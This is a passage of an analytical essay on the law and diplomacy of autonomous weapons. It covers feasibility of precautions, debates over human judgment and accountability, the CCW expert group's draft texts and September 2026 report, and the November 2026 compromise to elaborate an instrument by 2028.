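This weakens the claim that existing arrangements suffice. The general rules of IHL apply whatever the Pentagon decides, but the more specific limits are internal policy, which it can relax without asking Congress or any other state. Schmitt and Trumbull show that present law allows an army to use some autonomous weapons, but not that every army would choose limits as tight as those the United States set for itself in 2012.

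### War against an equal enemy

In 2021 Lieutenant General Charles Pede, then the US Army's top lawyer, and Colonel Peter Hayden published "The Eighteenth Gap". The paper added a legal gap to the army's list of gaps in its readiness for large-scale war. This gap is between what the law requires and what soldiers and the public have come to believe it requires. The Lieber Institute's *Multi-Domain Operations* traces it to habits and policies left over from earlier operations.

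During two decades of counterinsurgency, US forces often worked under rules much stricter than the law. A 2013 policy, for example, allowed some drone strikes only with "near certainty" that no civilian would die. Such rules made sense when commanders controlled the skies and could watch a house for days. *Closing the Gaps*, published on EJIL: Talk!, reports Pede's complaint that people now mistake these policies for law. An article distributed by DVIDS, the US military's media service, warns that today's senior army leaders grew up with detailed rules about when a commander had to approve a strike, and will default to them. Against an enemy with its own missiles and aircraft, an army that waits for such approval may lose soldiers and perhaps the battle.

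Much of this depends on the word "feasible" in the duty to verify targets. Schmitt gives the usual definition, which is what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, "including humanitarian and military considerations". Suppose an enemy rocket launcher will fire in five minutes, and checking whether a nearby farmhouse is empty would take fifteen. The full check is not feasible, so the law does not require it. Nor does a commander have to send a drone to look if the risk of losing it outweighs what it might reveal, or if the drone would be more useful elsewhere. In both cases the commander can lawfully act on less information than a counterinsurgency headquarters would have demanded.

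But if new software finds the launcher ten minutes earlier, the commander has time for the full check and must make it unless there is a good military reason not to. Faster analysis can therefore increase the precautions the law requires. The ban on disproportionate attacks does not depend on feasibility. If the commander expects excessive harm to the people in the farmhouse, the attack is unlawful however little time there is.

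Pede and Hayden are right that a preference for slow decisions is not a legal rule, and the ICRC's cautious wording on speed largely reflects this. But treating everything above the legal minimum as a mistake creates two problems. First, Modirzadeh (2025) examines how this argument can delegitimise outside scrutiny and make the legal minimum the most protection civilians get. Second, the minimum varies between countries. *Closing the Gaps* points out that US allies may have obligations under Additional Protocol I and the European Convention on Human Rights, so a precaution that an American officer regards as optional may be compulsory for an allied officer in the same headquarters.

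Some of the ICRC's limits would also restrict an army least in large-scale war, because many of the most urgent targets would be tanks, ships, radars and missiles. These are military by nature, and the ICRC would still let autonomous weapons attack them. But the military objection to requiring supervision is strong. War on the Rocks notes that US forces are preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and nobody can call off a munition that has lost contact. A strict rule on timely intervention would rule out some of the weapons that planners want most, unless it accepted tight limits on time and area instead.

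### Frightened and tired soldiers

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, disputes the idea that a weapon is unacceptable because it is not human in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Some critics say that machines will never comply with IHL because they lack human understanding and compassion. Heller replies that human soldiers kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion or anger, so it is wrong to judge machines against an ideal soldier who is calm, well informed and merciful.

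Like the ICRC, Marta Bo of the Asser Institute in The Hague rejects setting humans against autonomous weapons. Bo (2025) also disputes the comparison of machine error with human error. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, credit Heller with a useful warning against treating weapons as if they were people, but disagree substantially with him about the weapons' benefits and dangers. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answered both replies, including their charge that he was too optimistic about technology, and doubted that the four of them would ever agree.

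Average error rates also don't show how mistakes cluster. If each of a hundred soldiers has a 1% chance of mistaking a civilian truck for a rocket launcher on any given day, independently of the others, they will make about one such mistake a day between them, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is below one in a million. A hundred drones running the same program, which makes this mistake only in a kind of light that occurs one day in a hundred, would also average one mistake a day. But they would make a hundred mistakes on the day with that light and none on the other ninety-nine.

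Real cases fall in between. Faulty intelligence can mislead a whole battalion. Engineers who find a flaw in a program can correct every drone at once, which nobody can do with soldiers, but at machine speed the hundred strikes may be over before anyone finds the flaw. This is a reason to limit how many strikes can follow from one decision, even if the machine is better on average.

The other difficulty is holding people responsible. Schmitt is right that people remain answerable when a machine fires. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a crowded town has committed a war crime, and so has a commander who ordered it. Responsibility is harder to establish when a weapon passed its tests and then did something nobody expected. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons*, which sides with the ICRC on the need for human judgment,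 says that opaque algorithms make it very difficult to prove intent or negligence. Trumbull would ask whether the person acted recklessly, but concedes that this is hard to judge while armies have so little experience. Jensen points to Laura Dickinson's work on administrative accountability, meaning military inquiries, sanctions and reforms that do not depend on proving a crime. These could correct some failures, though they would not amount to a criminal conviction.

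Heller's objection refutes the assumption that people are naturally better at sparing civilians. It also weakens the ICRC's ethical point that a soldier can choose not to shoot, since the same soldier can choose to shoot when the law forbids it. But it does not refute the legal claim that a person must decide whether to attack and be accountable for that decision.

Some people who have seen human judgment fail still want to keep it. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) begins with a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. These were the kind of exhausted soldiers Heller's argument describes. Ramos was one of them, but argues for human judgment over autonomous weapons.

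## What have states agreed at the UN talks in Geneva?

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have agreed that lawful use of an autonomous weapon requires human control and judgment, but they have not agreed to negotiate a treaty on these weapons. In September 2026, after three years of drafting, they adopted a definition of the weapons and a set of possible rules. In November they set a 2028 deadline for developing an instrument, which may or may not be binding. Their drafts address speed only indirectly and leave out the software that advises commanders.

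### How consensus shaped the talks

The CCW has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so a proposal fails if one party objects. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out that any deal is likely to reflect a low common denominator. A state rarely has to use its veto, because when the others want an agreement before the session ends, threatening to object is often enough to get a sentence deleted.

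The parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them, which has led the discussions since 2017. In 2019 the group produced eleven guiding principles, which affirmed that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. The group's 2023 report added that control is necessary to comply with the law. It suggested limits on targets, duration, area and scale, much like those the ICRC had proposed in 2021, but offered them as guidance.

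Later in 2023 the parties told the group to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument could be a treaty or a political declaration, so states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could work on the same text. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired thirty days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. His successive drafts became known as the "rolling text".

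### What the drafts contained

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), dated 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. Setting the target's parameters in advance does not count as intervention. Sari (2026) quotes a similar version from the chair.

The definition became paragraph 25 of the draft report of July 2026, and delegates argued over it until the last day. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair said for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen and a category within which the weapon selects its own target. On this reading, the definition would cover a munition that searches for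 any bus of a certain model, but not a missile sent against one identified tank column.

Paragraph 32 of the July draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. This rule resembles the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons but is narrower. The December wording ties the test to the circumstances of use, so the same weapon might be lawful on the open sea and unlawful in a town.

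Paragraph 36 called for human judgment and control, and its subparagraphs (a) to (d) listed measures for putting them into practice. In the December version, states should:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for example by learning during use;
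- ensure that someone can deactivate it in time, "and/or" build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Paragraphs 38 and 39 covered the weapon's whole life cycle. They called for tests in realistic and varied conditions, and for adequately predictable and reliable targeting functions. Paragraph 39(c) also required traceability and explainability, which would help an investigator reconstruct what a weapon did and why.

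### What the September report left out

The group adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September, although the official date is 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Austria complained of fundamental last-minute changes by a few delegations.

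| Provision | Appeared in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment and control needed for compliance with the law | December 2025 and July 2026 drafts | Kept |
| Restriction to military objects | December 2025 draft | Gone by July 2026 |
| Duty not to make, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL | December 2025 draft | Cut by the chair in September |
| Limit on a weapon changing its own mission parameters | December 2025 draft | Missing, according to France |
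| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | July 2026 draft | Cut |
| Ethical considerations | December 2025 draft | Cut |

The removal of the predictability and reliability requirements matters most for the argument about human judgment. A commander who has to judge every strike in advance needs to know how the weapon will behave, and these requirements would have made developers provide that knowledge. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript of 3 September, some delegations objected that the terms had no agreed meaning in IHL, so the chair tried to keep them by adding an explanation of each. The terms were gone two days later, and the chair's later summary includes only a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects.

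Even so, the report weakens Eric Talbot Jensen's argument from the lack of consensus among states. Six years after he made it, all 128 parties accepted a text affirming that compliance depends on control and human judgment. But they did not accept that this changes the law. Türkiye put on record that these references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control of a weapon. It also said that "must" in the report only reflects obligations each state already has. Other states may read the text more broadly, but they would struggle to show that Türkiye agreed to that reading.

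### Does any of it limit speed?

The December text contains no maximum rate of fire and no minimum time for a human decision. Its most useful provision on speed is the limit on the number of engagements. If a weapon can make twenty strikes a minute and its commander has authorised three, it has to stop after about nine seconds, which gives a person time to find out what it hit. But the text lets each state set the number, and it says states "should" take these measures.

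The words "and/or" make the provision on timely deactivation weaker than it looks. A state could send out a munition that nobody can recall, provided it destroys itself after an hour. That would suit armed forces that expect to lose contact with their weapons, but a supervisor could not stop a mistaken strike. The chair's summary of the September report mentions no limit on time or speed either.

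The definition of autonomous weapons excludes software that only recommends targets. Under the December text, states should reduce automation bias and provide understandable interfaces, but only for people who work with autonomous weapons. These measures would not cover an officer who approves a thousand target nominations a day unless the software could also carry out the attacks.

### What the ICRC asked for

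The ICRC can speak and submit papers in the group, but it has no vote. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), issued that August, called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. It urged states to keep the definition, the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34, the detailed measures on judgment and control, and the requirements for testing and predictability. The September report fell short of the draft the ICRC had described as a baseline.

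The ICRC also wanted two additions that would take the text beyond existing law. One would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase comes almost word for word from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The ICRC repeated its argument about wounded and surrendering fighters and added that these weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Police may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon triggered by someone's presence would be unlikely to meet that test.

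The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC pointed out that earlier drafts had included such a restriction, although the December draft uses the looser term "military objects". Only the ICRC's wording clearly rules out a strike on a bus that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers.

On 25 August 2026, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General renewed their 2023 joint appeal and called the November conference "the clearest path available" to negotiations.

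### Where governments stood before November

Support for negotiations grew quickly. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* describes an earlier joint statement by 42 states, led by Brazil, which said that the draft elements were ready for negotiation. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states in favour. Human Rights Watch put the figure at 76 after the September session, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. A majority would be enough in most organisations, but the CCW decides by consensus.

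A week after adopting the report, the parties discussed what should follow. Their statements appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an unofficial transcript of the preparatory meeting. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the committee on the subject in November, praised the report as a solid foundation but did not state Peru's own position on what should follow.

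France said the next mandate could be to negotiate, but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus. France and Germany had both joined the statement by the 42 states. Britain, which had not joined it, asked for a new mandate with broad support and avoided the word "negotiation". Austria and South Africa wanted negotiations to begin, and Austria warned that another round of discussion would not settle anything left open in September.

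The United States asked for several more years, extra sessions and specialist subgroups to work out how existing IHL applies. This request is consistent with its view that existing law is sufficient. The US delegate said that developing an instrument would require more detailed legal and technical work than before.

Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said each state should decide how to exercise control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. China supported developing rules within the CCW and a mutually acceptable mandate, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. India wanted more deliberation and warned against stigmatising the technology.

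### The November compromise

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations on new rules. According to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International, about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and negotiators spent much of the final night on a few words.

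States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The word goes further than "discuss" because it points towards a text, but it doesn't commit anyone to a treaty, as "negotiate" would. States still haven't decided whether the accord would be legally binding, a question the 2023 mandate had set aside.

The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it a watered-down mandate. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Each description is partly fair, because the talks had a deadline and an agreed set of elements to work from, but Russia had given up very little to keep them going.

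In August the ICRC asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027, but the conference did not grant it. Three days after the conference closed, the ICRC's president took the call for human control to the UN Security Council.

### The General Assembly's two tracks

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a single state cannot block its resolutions, but the resolutions do not bind states. The Assembly deals with autonomous weapons and other military AI in separate resolutions.

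The UN General Assembly has mostly urged the CCW's parties to make progress on autonomous weapons. Resolution 80/57, from the session that opened in September 2025, called on them to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". The November outcome did not go that far.

Decision-support software belongs to the other track. Resolution 79/239 asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. In the resulting report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), states described speed as a chief advantage of AI, but their concerns included shorter decision times, loss of human control and excessive trust in machines. The ICRC sent its sixteen recommendations on decision-support systems to this process, including the one on "tactical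 patience".

These discussions are at a much earlier stage. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes the first informal UN exchanges on the subject, held over three days in June 2026. It says they might lead to a permanent forum, but that the great powers are reluctant to develop joint norms. The exchanges are therefore the forum furthest from producing rules, though states have talked most openly about speed there.

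### Should supporters leave the CCW?

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines moved their negotiations outside the CCW in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997, and supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did the same a decade later. Both treaties set stronger rules than consensus would have allowed, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

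The main reason to keep the talks in the CCW is that limits on autonomous weapons would protect few civilians if the armies with the most advanced ones ignored them. A state is also less likely to accept limits that its enemy has rejected. In 2025, for example, five of Russia's European neighbours decided to leave the mine treaty, which Russia has never joined. South Africa, one of the countries pressing for negotiations, warned that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions. South Korea, India and Japan also wanted to keep the talks in the CCW.

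But the major powers' participation helps only if they might eventually accept something. Russia calls the CCW the best possible platform while rejecting any new restriction, and the consensus rule lets it hold both positions without consequence. If the parties spend two more years restating existing law, armies will have deployed many more of these weapons by then.

A possible middle course is for a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol, which Article 8 of the Convention allows. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore raised this option in a working paper, and Panama later suggested exploring it. A majority is 65, and 70 parties already say they want negotiations, though some of them might not support a conference that Russia and the United States oppose. A conference would stop one state from preventing negotiations from starting, but it would still need consensus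 on a text.

The choice of forum also depends on which rule supporters want most. A ban on weapons that target people could do some good without the major powers, as the mine ban did, because it would give companies, banks and allied armies a clear rule to follow. Limits on duration or on the number of strikes depend much more on the cooperation of the armed forces that use the weapons. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a munition searched for twenty minutes or two hours, and a treaty among states that own few such munitions would do little to help them find out.
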